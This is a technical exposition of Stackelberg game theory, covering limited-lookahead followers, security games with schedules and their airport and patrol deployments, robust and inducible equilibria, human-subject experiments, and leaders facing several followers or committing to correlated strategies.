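A follower may also choose badly because he cannot see far enough ahead. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) studies a follower who assigns a number to every position in the tree. At each decision, he looks a fixed number of moves ahead and, given the leader's commitment, picks the action that leads to the highest expected number at that depth. He may later abandon his plan, because he can see further once he has moved.

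This can make threats useless. In the threat tree, a follower who looks one move ahead compares the 0.9 from going right with the value he assigns to the position after "left". If that value is 1, his payoff when the leader yields, he goes left whatever she threatens, and her best option is to yield and get 0.1. If he looks two moves ahead, he sees the punishment and the threat works. In the promise tree, the follower's short sight can help the leader. If he assigns more than 0.4 to the position after "right", he goes right without a promise, and she can take 1 instead of the 0.644 from her best commitment.

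When the follower looks one move ahead and nothing is hidden from him, the leader cannot influence which actions he thinks are best and can only prepare for how he chooses among them. If he breaks ties by a fixed rule, she knows his moves in advance and plays a best response. If he breaks ties against her, they in effect play a zero-sum game restricted to his favourite actions, and a linear program can solve this game in polynomial time.

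The leader's problem is much harder when ties are broken in her favour. Suppose chance picks one of two clauses, either "x, y or z is true" or "x, y or z is false". The follower sees the clause and names one of the three variables, and he is indifferent among them. The leader learns only which variable he named, and calls it true or false. She gets 1 if her call satisfies the clause.

If he breaks ties in her favour, she can commit to calling x true and y false. He then names x for the first clause and y for the second, and she gets 1. If he breaks ties against her, he can always name x. Her call then fits only one of the two clauses, so she expects at most ½. She can secure ½ by tossing a fair coin.

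With many clauses and a friendly follower, the leader's best commitment is an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Kroer and Sandholm use this to prove that even finding a commitment guaranteed to give her more than 7/8 of the best possible payoff is NP-hard. If the follower looks at least two moves ahead or has imperfect information, finding her best commitment is NP-hard under every tie-breaking rule.

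Mixed-integer programs handle these harder cases. When the follower breaks ties against the leader, the program selects a set of actions to be the follower's best responses and makes each one better for the follower, by a small margin, than any action outside the set. Once that set is fixed, the choice within it is again a zero-sum game.

In tests of the hostile version on small poker games, Kuhn poker, which has three cards and 55 nodes, took less than 0.2 seconds to solve. A game with two kings, two jacks and 199 nodes usually took less than 2 seconds, although a few cases with two-move lookahead took about 10 seconds. A game with 1,935 nodes remained unsolved after two hours.

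In the basic tests, the follower valued each position at exactly what it would be worth in a Nash equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, a leader who moved first could still exploit him if he looked one move ahead, but not if he looked two ahead. Random errors in his valuations increased her winnings. The leader needs to know these valuations, and Kroer and Sandholm warn that if she misjudges them, the follower may be able to exploit her instead. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* addresses this risk by letting her plan for uncertainty about his valuations.

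## Guarding two targets: security games and nearly indifferent attackers

Security planning is the best-known use of strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and its follower is an attacker whose judgement the leader cannot rely on. Suppose the leader is a defender with one guard and two targets, A and B. She announces how often the guard will be at each, and an attacker then picks one target. If that target is unguarded, an attack on A gives him 3 and her −8, while an attack on B gives him 1 and her −1. If it is guarded, both players get 0.

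| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard A** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Guard B** | −8, 3 | 0, 0 |

Let c be the probability that the guard is at A. The attacker expects 3(1 − c) from attacking A and c from attacking B, so he is indifferent at c = 3/4 and prefers B above that. The defender expects to lose 8(1 − c) if the attacker chooses A and c if he chooses B. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, she guards A three quarters of the time, he attacks B, and her expected loss is 0.75. If he broke the tie by attacking A, her expected loss would be 2.

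Without commitment, the defender also guards A three quarters of the time. With any other coverage, the attacker would always attack the same target, and she would then want the guard there. He attacks A with probability 1/9, which makes her expected loss 8/9 wherever she puts the guard. As in the inspection game, commitment helps her only by changing his response.

### The same coverage with or without surveillance

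A defender often doesn't know whether an attacker will watch her patrols before he acts. She should use the strong Stackelberg coverage if he will, but a Nash equilibrium is the more natural guide if he won't. In the two-target game both give the same coverage, so she doesn't need to find out. Korzhyk and colleagues prove the same for a large class of security games.

In their model, each guard follows a schedule, a set of targets the guard can protect together, such as an air marshal's outbound and return flights. Payoffs depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether it has a guard. A guard there always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but not necessarily by the same amount.

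They first show that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. The proof replaces her payoffs with the negatives of his, which makes the game zero-sum. It keeps her coverage but changes his attack probabilities. It multiplies each target's probability by the amount a guard there raises her payoff from an attack, divides by the amount the guard lowers his, and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the two-target game, probabilities of 1/9 and 8/9 become 1/9 × 8/3 = 8/27 and 8/9 × 1 = 24/27, which rescale to 1/4 and 3/4. The conversion preserves her ranking of coverages, so each equilibrium of one game corresponds to an equilibrium of the other.

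In security games, as in zero-sum games, any equilibrium strategy of one player therefore forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Whichever equilibrium coverage the defender picks, it is a best response to the attacker's equilibrium strategy, although her payoff may still depend on which equilibrium strategy the attacker uses.

The strong Stackelberg coverage is one of these Nash strategies if a guard who can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of it. Suppose an optimal commitment gave the attacker more than the lowest payoff the defender can hold him to. She could start from a coverage that holds him to that payoff, then withdraw protection from the targets that were his best replies to the supposed optimum until each gives him very slightly more. The subset condition allows this. Those targets are again his best replies, but each has more protection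 than under the supposed optimum. She does better whichever one he attacks, so the original commitment was not optimal.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example without the condition, in which one guard protects either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Target | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
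| 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the guard protects the first pair with probability p, the attacker expects 5 − 3p from target 1 and 4 − p from target 2. The defender wants him to attack target 1, and he is willing to if p is at most ½. She commits to p = ½ and gets 9.5, and her guard spends the other half of the time at targets that nobody would attack. In simultaneous play she has no reason to waste the guard like this, so she protects the first pair all the time, he attacks target 2, and she gets −2.

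Suppose the guard could also protect target 2 alone. She would then always protect target 2 and also protect target 1 two thirds of the time. The attacker would get 3 from either target and would attack target 1, giving her about 9.67. This coverage is also a Nash strategy, because the attacker can always get at least 3 by attacking target 2.

Airport checkpoints satisfy the subset condition because each covers a single place. Air marshals, however, have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but the attacker would have to believe the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking. In Korzhyk and colleagues' computer experiments, the strong Stackelberg coverage was nearly always a Nash strategy even without the condition. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023) finds that an equilibrium may not exist when several defenders face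 scheduling limits. With two defenders, an equilibrium does exist under the subset condition, along with some milder restrictions.

The agreement fails more often when the attacker can strike several targets at once. In one example, the attacker strikes two of three targets and the defender has one guard. He always strikes the first target, where a guard reduces her loss by 2. She loses 10 if he strikes the second target unguarded, 9 if it is guarded, and at most 1 if he strikes the third. In simultaneous play, the guard stays at the first target, he strikes the first two, and she loses 10. If she commits to guarding the second target half the time, he is willing to strike the third instead, and she loses 2 in total.

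Commitment can greatly increase the defender's payoff even when it doesn't change her coverage. In one of Letchford's two-target games, she covers each target half the time with or without commitment. When the parameter e is 0.01, she gets 0.75 with commitment and about 0.02 without it.

### Deployments

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) report in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* that Los Angeles International Airport has used ARMOR since August 2007 and the US air marshals have used IRIS since October 2009. They give the example of an airport with six terminals and four teams of bomb-sniffing dogs. In 2011, the Coast Guard began scheduling patrols in the port of Boston with a program called PROTECT. Bulinski and colleagues also list systems for ticket inspections on public transport and for patrols against poachers.

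### A reply the defender cannot induce

We can assume that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour because the defender can guard A slightly more than three quarters of the time, which makes B the attacker's only best reply. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) gives a weaker reason: when there is only one follower, it could be reasonable to expect him to break ties in the leader's favour, since he loses nothing by it, but this is hard to believe of a terrorist.

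Writers on security games also applied this defence to games with scheduling limits. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that it can fail there. In one of their examples, a single guard can protect either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

| Target | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
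|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | −3 | −8 | 4 |

If the guard protects the first three targets with probability p, the attacker expects 1 − 2p, 2 − 4p, 3 − 6p and 12p − 8 from the four targets. His payoff from target 2 is always the average of his payoffs from targets 1 and 3, so target 2 can never be his only best reply. At p = ½, the first three targets all give him 0. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium he attacks target 2, and the defender gets 50. But if p is slightly lower, he attacks target 3, and if it is slightly higher, he attacks target 1. Either way, she gets about 0.

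Guo and colleagues define the utility guarantee of a commitment as the most the defender can secure under adverse ties with commitments arbitrarily close to it. Their remedy, the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, picks the commitment with the highest guarantee, which equals the lower end of von Stengel and Zamir's payoff interval. It always exists, and one can compute it as follows:

1. For each target, use a linear program to find the largest margin by which the attacker can be made to prefer it to every other target.
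2. Drop the targets whose margin is not positive. If several targets always look the same to the attacker, treat them as one and assume he attacks the worst of them for the defender.
3. Find the strong Stackelberg equilibrium of the game that remains.

In the example, this removes target 2. The defender then sets p = 9/14, where the attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 4. If he attacks target 4, she gets 123/14, or about 8.8. She can secure almost this much by raising p slightly, which makes target 4 his only best reply.

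Guo and colleagues' leading example also has four targets and one guard. The defender's payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is −1/3, but commitments close to it guarantee her only −2/3. The inducible equilibrium guarantees her −1/2. They warn that overestimating the defender's payoff could also lead an agency to buy too few guards or the wrong equipment.

The difficulty disappears under the subset condition if the target the attacker picks has some protection. The defender can then withdraw a little of that protection without changing anything else, so the attacker strictly prefers that target. If the guard could skip target 2 in the first example, the defender would send the guard to the first three targets with probability 9/14 and have the guard skip target 2 on one in nine of those rounds. She would get about 57.1 from an attack on target 2, and nearly as much if she had to rule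 out ties.

To see how common the problem is, Guo and colleagues generated 50 random games in each of ten settings, with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards. In 18% to 38% of the games, depending on the setting, the value of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium was higher than the payoff its commitment guaranteed. In 4% to 14% of the games, another commitment guaranteed a higher payoff.

These rates depend on how they drew the payoffs, which were whole numbers between −5 and 5. Such payoffs often produce a target that can tie for the attacker's best choice but can never be strictly best. By the same argument as for persuasion games, payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution would almost never produce such a target.

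Changing the payoffs slightly does not make the defender much safer in practice, however. If the attacker gets −1.99 instead of −2 at a guarded target 2, the defender can induce an attack there and get about 50. But she must keep p between about 49.75% and 50.25%, and the attacker never prefers target 2 to the alternatives by more than 0.005.

### Why a mixed optimum is usually unstable

Unstable equilibria, in which the follower has another best response that is worse for the leader, are also common in games without schedules. Bulinski and colleagues' theorem that a mixed optimum is almost surely unstable holds even if only the leader's payoffs are random. Random follower payoffs matter only for pure optima, which they make almost surely stable because the follower then has only one best response to each pure action.

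The two-target game illustrates the proof if the attacker's payoffs stay fixed and the defender's four payoffs are drawn at random. He attacks A when c is between 0 and 3/4, and B when c is between 3/4 and 1. Her payoff is linear in c on each range and so is highest at an end, which means her best commitment is 0, 3/4 or 1. Commitments 0 and 1 are pure and leave him a single best reply, while 3/4 is mixed and leaves him indifferent. At 3/4, the two attacks give her equal payoffs only by coincidence.

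With more actions, the corners of the best-reply regions replace 0, 3/4 and 1. The follower's payoffs alone determine these corners, so the leader's random payoffs almost never make two replies equally good for her at any of them.

A similar calculation bounds the probability of a small gap. Suppose the defender's four payoffs in the two-target game are drawn uniformly between −W and W. At c = 3/4, one of these payoffs has weight 3/4 in her expected payoff from an attack on B. With the other three fixed, her expected payoffs from the two attacks differ by at most Δ only if this one falls in an interval of length 2Δ/(3/4) = 8Δ/3, which has probability at most 4Δ/(3W). When W is 8, a gap of 0.1 or less has probability at most 1/60. With the original payoffs, the gap is 1.25.

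In a larger game, the bound's constant is the sum of such terms over every corner and every pair of replies. It grows with the size of the table, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for very large games. The theorem also assumes that every entry in the leader's table is drawn separately. Security games with more targets break this assumption, because the defender loses the same amount from an attack on an unguarded target wherever her guards are. Guo and colleagues consider ties normal in security games because efficient schedules avoid giving any target more protection than it needs.

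The theorem is compatible with the generic uniqueness of the leader's value, because uniqueness concerns the payoff she can approach, not what happens at the one commitment that would attain it. If the defender guards A with probability 0.751, she loses 0.751 under any tie-breaking rule, so both the strong and the weak value are −0.75. But the attacker would give up only 0.004 by attacking A instead of B, and she would then lose about 1.99. The defender can therefore approach the unique value against a hostile attacker who always maximizes his own payoff, but she can lose much more against one who accepts slightly less than his maximum.

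### A follower who wants only a good enough result

Bulinski and colleagues also study a follower who cares only about whether his payoff reaches a threshold. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game is satisfied with any payoff of at least 1. He then values an unguarded A and an unguarded B equally, so the defender needs to guard A only slightly more than half the time to make him attack B. Her loss falls from 0.75 to about 0.5.

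Earlier work conjectured that, with favourable ties, the leader never does worse against such a follower. Bulinski and colleagues prove this for games in which the original optimal commitment is pure, but find counterexamples among games with a mixed one. The following payoffs fit their construction:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

An ordinary follower is willing to play R if the leader plays D at least half the time, so she commits to playing U and D with equal probability and gets 3. Now suppose the follower only wants a payoff of at least 1. L always gives him that, but R does so only when she plays D. If she plays U with any positive probability, he plays L and she gets at most 1. Her best commitment is therefore to play D for certain, which gives her 2 if he breaks the tie between L and R in her favour.

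### Leaving a margin

The leader can protect herself against nearly optimal replies by planning for all of them. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, assume that the follower may choose any pure reply that gives him less than d below his best payoff, and that he picks the one that is worst for the leader. Her payoff in a robust Stackelberg equilibrium is

**V(d) = max over x of min { L(x, y) : F(x, y) > max over y′ of F(x, y′) − d }**

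In the two-target game, B is better for the attacker than A by 4c − 3 when c is above 3/4. With d = 0.2, the defender needs this difference to be at least 0.2, so she guards A with probability 0.8, which raises her loss from 0.75 to 0.8. Her loss is (3 + d)/4 for any d up to 5/9. For a larger d, she uses her maximin coverage, guarding A with probability 8/9, and loses 8/9 whichever target he attacks.

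| Probability of guarding A | Loss, favourable tie | Loss, adverse tie | Worst loss if he gives up less than 0.2 | Worst loss if he may attack either target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 8/9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The defender doesn't have to know why the attacker chooses badly. The attacker may misjudge the payoffs or the coverage, for example. A coverage of 0.8 protects her if his estimate of it is off by less than five percentage points, because he still believes she guards A more than three quarters of the time.

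The strict inequality in the definition ensures that a robust equilibrium exists. At c = 0.8, attacking A gives the attacker exactly 0.2 less than attacking B. If the definition included that reply, the defender would lose 1.6 there and would want the smallest coverage above 0.8, which does not exist. With the strict inequality, Gan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in every finite game for every positive d. A reply strictly inside the margin stays inside after a small enough change in the commitment, so the defender's worst case can't jump upwards as she moves away from a commitment. A function with this property attains its maximum.

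How much the leader loses by keeping the margin depends on the inducibility gap, Δ, a term from Gan and colleagues. Δ is the largest number such that, for every reply, the leader has a commitment that makes that reply better for the follower than every other reply by at least Δ. In the two-target game, always guarding B makes attacking A better for the attacker by 3, and always guarding A makes attacking B better by 1, so Δ = 1.

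If d is less than Δ, the leader can put weight 1 − d/Δ on her strong Stackelberg commitment and weight d/Δ on the commitment that makes the reply she wants better than all others by Δ. Under this mixture, that reply beats all others by at least d. In the two-target game, this gives 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, which is the robust optimum. If her payoffs lie between 0 and 1, her robust payoff is at most d/Δ below her strong Stackelberg payoff, so it approaches that payoff as d goes to zero.

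This reassurance is weak when Δ is small. In Guo and colleagues' first example, Δ is zero because the attacker can never strictly prefer target 2, and the robust payoff approaches 8.8 instead of 50. In the version with −1.99, Δ is 0.005 and the robust payoff approaches 50, but a margin of d = 0.01 lowers it to just under 8.8.

Robust commitments are also harder to compute. The leader must choose which replies to leave within the margin, and n replies have 2ⁿ subsets. Gan and colleagues' exact algorithm searches these subsets, which is practical for a handful of targets. They prove that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, even coming within 1/(2n) of the best robust payoff is NP-hard. The strong Stackelberg and maximin commitments are easier to compute, but they are unreliable substitutes. In one of their games, both fall at least ¼ short of the robust payoff.

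### Experiments with human attackers

Pita and colleagues tested six ways of choosing the strategy a defender commits to against human players. They had 218 subjects play 2,960 games in four settings based on security at the Los Angeles airport, under four conditions that differed in how well the subjects could observe the defender's strategy. Three of the six methods came from the researchers' new program, and one from DOBSS, the exact solver in use at the airport. The other two were simple baselines, maximin and choosing every action with equal probability.

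The new program adds two ideas to the exact solver. The first is a margin for nearly optimal replies, much like d. Gan and colleagues criticise how the program treats replies exactly at the edge of the margin, because the follower in effect breaks ties against the leader inside the margin but in her favour at its edge. The second is anchoring, a tendency to judge the probabilities of a set of events as more even than they are. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game gives 20% weight to an even split. If the defender guards A with probability 0.75, the attacker perceives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7 and attacks A, and she loses 2. She has to guard A with probability 0.8125 for him to perceive 0.75.

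The version that combined both ideas earned the defender significantly more than existing methods, and the program ran at least as fast as earlier ones. The simple baselines sometimes did better than the exact solver. Pita and colleagues found signs of anchoring under all four conditions, so better observation did not remove the bias.

The subjects were playing a game, and real attackers may plan more carefully. But a few mistakes are enough to make the exact solution a poor choice. In the two-target game, a defender who guards A with probability 0.75 loses 0.75 + 1.25q if a share q of attackers choose A. Once q exceeds 1/9, she loses more than the 8/9 she would lose with her maximin coverage.

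## Two followers: when leading can hurt

So far, only one follower has responded to the leader's commitment. When several followers see it, each one's best response also depends on what the others do, so the usual assumption is that they play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018) point out in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* that they might instead move one after another or cooperate.

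Let N(x) be the set of the followers' Nash equilibria after the leader commits to x, and let y list all their strategies. In the optimistic version of a multi-follower Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader gets

**V(optimistic) = max { L(x, y) : y ∈ N(x) }**

This is the strong Stackelberg formula with N(x) in place of BR(x), but it makes a stronger assumption. A single indifferent follower loses nothing by favouring the leader. With several followers, the optimistic version assumes they play the leader's preferred equilibrium, even though they may care a great deal about which one they play.

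### A team against an adversary

Suppose two teammates and an adversary each choose 0 or 1. If all three choices match, the adversary loses 1 and each teammate gains 1. Otherwise everyone gets 0. The adversary is the leader, and p is the probability that she plays 1. The expected payoffs are as follows, with hers first:

| | Second teammate plays 0 | Second teammate plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First teammate plays 0** | −(1 − p), 1 − p, 1 − p | 0, 0, 0 |
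| **First teammate plays 1** | 0, 0, 0 | −p, p, p |

Simultaneous play has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, the adversary always plays one number and both teammates play the other. She gets 0, and neither teammate can produce a match by switching alone. In the third, each player tosses a fair coin, and she gets −¼.

Now suppose she announces p first. The teammates can both play 1 if p is at least ½ and both play 0 otherwise. This is an equilibrium between them, because a teammate who switches alone gets nothing. She then loses the larger of p and 1 − p, so her best announcement is p = ½, which gives her −½. This is worse than her payoff in any equilibrium of simultaneous play.

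Under the most favourable selection, she announces that she will always play 1, both teammates play 0, and she gets 0. Payoffs in between are also possible. For example, if she announces p = 0.7 and both teammates play 0, she gets −0.3. She has no reason to change her announcement if the teammates would respond to any other by both playing her more likely number. Her payoffs in the subgame perfect equilibria of the commitment game therefore fill the interval from −½ to 0.

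Leading can hurt her because she gives up the ability to react. In simultaneous play, teammates who both always played 1 would lose to an adversary who played 0, so they have to be unpredictable, and independent coin tosses often give them different numbers. Once she has committed, they no longer need to be unpredictable. A single follower who chose both numbers would hold her to −½ with or without commitment, because he could toss one coin for both. The minimax theorem covers that case but not teammates who randomise separately.

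### Why she cannot steer the team

The inspector could break a tie by inspecting slightly more often, but a similar adjustment would not help the adversary. Suppose she announces p = 0.9 and hopes that both teammates will play 0. Each then gets 0.1, and would get nothing by switching alone. But if both play 1, each gets 0.9 and would also lose by switching alone. Both equilibria are strict for every p between 0 and 1, so no small change in her announcement can eliminate the one she dislikes.

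At p = 1, where the leader hopes to get 0, each follower is indifferent if his teammate plays 0. Lowering p slightly gives him a reason to play 0 too, but both playing 1 remains an equilibrium and is far better for the team. So the inducement argument for favourable ties doesn't apply to the choice between the followers' equilibria.

Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions about two-player games no longer hold with three or more players. Their result on teams applies when all followers have the same payoff and the leader's payoff is its negative. Her lowest payoff as a leader is then never above her lowest Nash payoff, for these reasons:

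1. After any announcement, the team can play whichever combination of actions gives it the highest payoff. No member can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium among the followers.
2. If the team always responds this way, she can get only her maximin payoff against a team that acts as one player.
3. In simultaneous play she can always use her maximin lottery, so no Nash equilibrium gives her less.

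The difference can be large. In 1997, von Stengel and Daphne Koller studied how much a team can guarantee itself when its members randomise independently. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) explains that a team that can correlate its choices acts like one player in a two-player zero-sum game. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) shows that with n players in total and m actions each, correlation can multiply the team's guarantee by m to the power n − 2. For example, if three teammates and an adversary each choose one of ten numbers, the adversary loses at most 1/1000 in a simultaneous equilibrium but can lose 1/10 if she leads.

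Leading can also hurt her in nearby generic games. Suppose every payoff in the two-number game changes by at most 0.01. If the teammates play 1 with independent probabilities a and b, both play 1 with probability ab and both play 0 with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). These probabilities cannot both exceed ¼, so in simultaneous play she can always choose a number that limits her loss to 0.26. If she leads, the team can still coordinate on the number she is more likely to play, and she then loses at least 0.49. Neither teammate gains by switching alone, since each gets at least 0.49 by coordinating and at most 0.01 by switching.

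The leader's value isn't unique in these nearby games either. If she announces p = 0.97, both followers playing 0 is still an equilibrium, and she loses at most 0.04 in it. With only one follower, the leader's value is unique for almost all payoffs.

### Optimistic and pessimistic selection

Li and colleagues warn that the equilibrium the leader prefers may be worse for every follower than another equilibrium. In their example, the leader and two followers each choose 0 or 1. The followers get nothing unless their choices match, and the leader loses the sum of their payoffs.

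| Leader plays | Both followers play 0 | Both followers play 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4, 2, 2 | −6, 3, 3 |
| 1 | −2, 1, 1 | −200, 100, 100 |

Both columns are equilibria for the followers whatever the leader plays. An optimistic leader plays 1 and hopes for −2, but the followers much prefer the equilibrium that gives them 100 each and her −200 to the one that gives them 1 each. She could have limited her loss to 6 by playing 0.

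A pessimistic leader plans for the equilibrium in N(x) that is worst for her. Coniglio and colleagues do not assume that followers would agree on either the best or the worst equilibrium for the leader. They use the two cases to find the range of payoffs she might get. Pessimism doesn't always match the followers' interests either, as another of their games shows. The leader announces the probability r of her second action, which leads to these payoffs:

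| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 − r, 1 − r | 5 + 5r, 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, ½, ½ | 0, 1 − r, 1 − r |

(Top, Right) is always an equilibrium and the best outcome for both followers. An optimistic leader sets r = 1 and gets 10. But once r reaches ½, (Bottom, Left) is also an equilibrium, because a follower who deviates alone gets 1 − r, which is at most ½. A pessimistic leader therefore keeps r just below ½. She can get as close to 7.5 as she likes but cannot reach it.

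Even if the followers want to help, a small error in the commitment can remove the equilibrium the leader was counting on. In another example from Coniglio and colleagues, the best equilibrium gives the leader 200 but exists only if she plays each of two actions exactly half the time. After a tiny error, the followers' only equilibrium gives her about 50.5. Always playing the second action would have guaranteed her 100.

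Followers who only approximate an equilibrium can also hurt the leader. Li and colleagues illustrate this with essentially the following game. Two followers each choose a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and each gets the product of the two numbers. The leader chooses a number a ≥ 0 and gets 4a − a² minus 2a times that product.

The followers' only exact equilibrium is for both to choose 0. If either chose a positive number, the other would always want to choose a higher one. A leader who relies on this equilibrium sets a = 2 and expects 4. But if both followers choose numbers very close to 1, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by switching, and the leader gets almost 0. Setting a = 1 guarantees her at least 1. Li and colleagues therefore define a robust value for the leader by taking the near-equilibrium that is worst for her and letting the permitted error shrink to zero.

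### Existence and computation

In a finite game, an optimal commitment exists under optimistic selection. By Nash's theorem, the followers have at least one equilibrium after every commitment. The general continuity argument for one follower then also applies here, because the pairs (x, y) with y in N(x) again form a closed and bounded set.

In *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games*, Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026) apply this argument to followers whose payoffs have several components and whose options may depend on each other's choices. Such games may have no equilibrium, so Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya have to assume that at least one commitment leads to an equilibrium.

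The pessimistic optimum can fail to exist because a new equilibrium may appear suddenly, as (Bottom, Left) does at r = ½. Deepan and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Suppose the leader's worst-case payoff approaches its supremum along a sequence of commitments. The limit of these commitments is optimal if every follower equilibrium at that limit is a limit of equilibria at nearby commitments.

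The four-step existence proof for one follower, which used polytopes and linear payoffs, still works if the followers use only pure strategies. It fails if they randomise, because expected payoffs then contain products of their probabilities. However, followers limited to pure strategies may have no equilibrium. Coniglio and colleagues show that in large games with independent, uniformly distributed payoffs, some commitment almost certainly leads to a pure equilibrium.

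The next table gives their summary of how hard the leader's problem is with a fixed number of followers, at least two:

| Selection | Followers use pure strategies | Followers may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | polynomial time | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Pessimistic | NP-hard; with three or more followers, even to approximate | NP-hard, even to approximate |

"Even to approximate" means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a payoff within any polynomial factor of the best one. The top-left entry is easy because solving one linear program for each combination of follower actions is enough.

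A pessimistic leader must also control which other equilibria exist. In the hardness proof for two followers, each action stands for a point in a network. Both followers choosing the same point is an equilibrium exactly when the leader plays that point with at least a certain small probability. If two linked points both reach this probability, she risks a negative payoff. She does best by spreading her probability evenly over the largest set of points with no links between them, which gives her (J − 1)/J if the set has J points. Finding this set is a well-known NP-hard problem.

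Some algorithms avoid the choice between equilibria by restricting the followers' game. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025), for example, assumes that this game is strongly monotone, so it has only one equilibrium.

### Commitment to correlated strategies

The leader can sometimes do better by sending the followers private recommendations. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011), she announces a probability distribution over everyone's actions and draws a combination from it. She then plays her own part and privately tells each follower his. The distribution must make each follower willing to obey if the others do.

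With one follower, private signals can help the leader in a game tree but not in a one-shot game, because there she could just commit to the lottery over her own actions that accompanies her best recommendation. With two followers, she may need to tell one of them something that the other doesn't know.

In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the leader manages a wildlife refuge, and the followers are a lion and a photographer. Places A and B are in the open. The manager chooses A or B, the lion chooses A, B or a hiding place, and the photographer chooses A, B or home. Their payoffs are:

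- The manager gets 2 if she is in the same place as the lion, 1 if the lion is at the other open place, and 0 if he hides.
- The lion gets 1 if he avoids both humans and 0 otherwise.
- The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for going out and missing him.

If the manager commits to an ordinary lottery that sends her sometimes to A and sometimes to B, the lion is never safe in the open, so he hides and she gets 0. If she always goes to A, the lion can go to B. But if he did so more than half the time, the photographer would go there too, and the lion would rather hide. The manager therefore gets at most ½.

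With private recommendations, the manager can toss a fair coin to choose her own place, send the lion to the other one and tell the photographer to stay at home. The photographer doesn't know where the lion is, so going out would give him ½ × 2 = 1, the same as staying at home. The lion is safe, and the manager always gets 1. She cannot do better, because the lion can get 1 by hiding and so will not accept any risk of meeting her.

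In a correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game, she gets 0, because if the lion ever came out, she would disobey her instruction and go to him.

The plan relies on favourable ties, since the lion does equally well by hiding. But unlike the adversary in the team game, the manager can adjust to a small change in payoffs. Suppose hiding is worth only 0.99 to the lion, and the manager tells him to hide 1% of the time, still choosing her own place by a fair coin even then. The lion is then at each of A and B at most 49.5% of the time, so the photographer stays at home. The lion now strictly prefers to come out when the manager tells him to. Obeying is the followers' only equilibrium, and the manager gets 0.99, whereas an ordinary lottery would still give her only about ½.

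Recommendations do not protect the adversary from the team. Whatever she tells the teammates, they can ignore it and both play the number she is more likely to play. Neither teammate can gain by being the only one to obey, so she still loses at least ½.

If the followers do obey, one linear program finds the best correlated commitment for any number of players, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Conitzer and Korzhyk solved 50 random games for each number of players, with ten actions per player. The recommendations were correlated in 84% of the three-player solutions and 98% of the four-player ones. In some structured families of games, such as one where payoffs depend on the lowest effort any player makes, the recommendations were never correlated.

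*Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2019) extends correlated commitment to several leaders, who can each opt out and become a follower before play begins. The recommendations may depend on who has opted out and in what order. A commitment is stable if no leader would gain by opting out while the others stay in. Every game has a stable commitment, because the leaders can use the same correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game whoever opts out, so a leader who leaves gains nothing. However, in some games the leaders cannot find a plan that is both stable and efficient for the remaining leaders after every possible sequence of departures.
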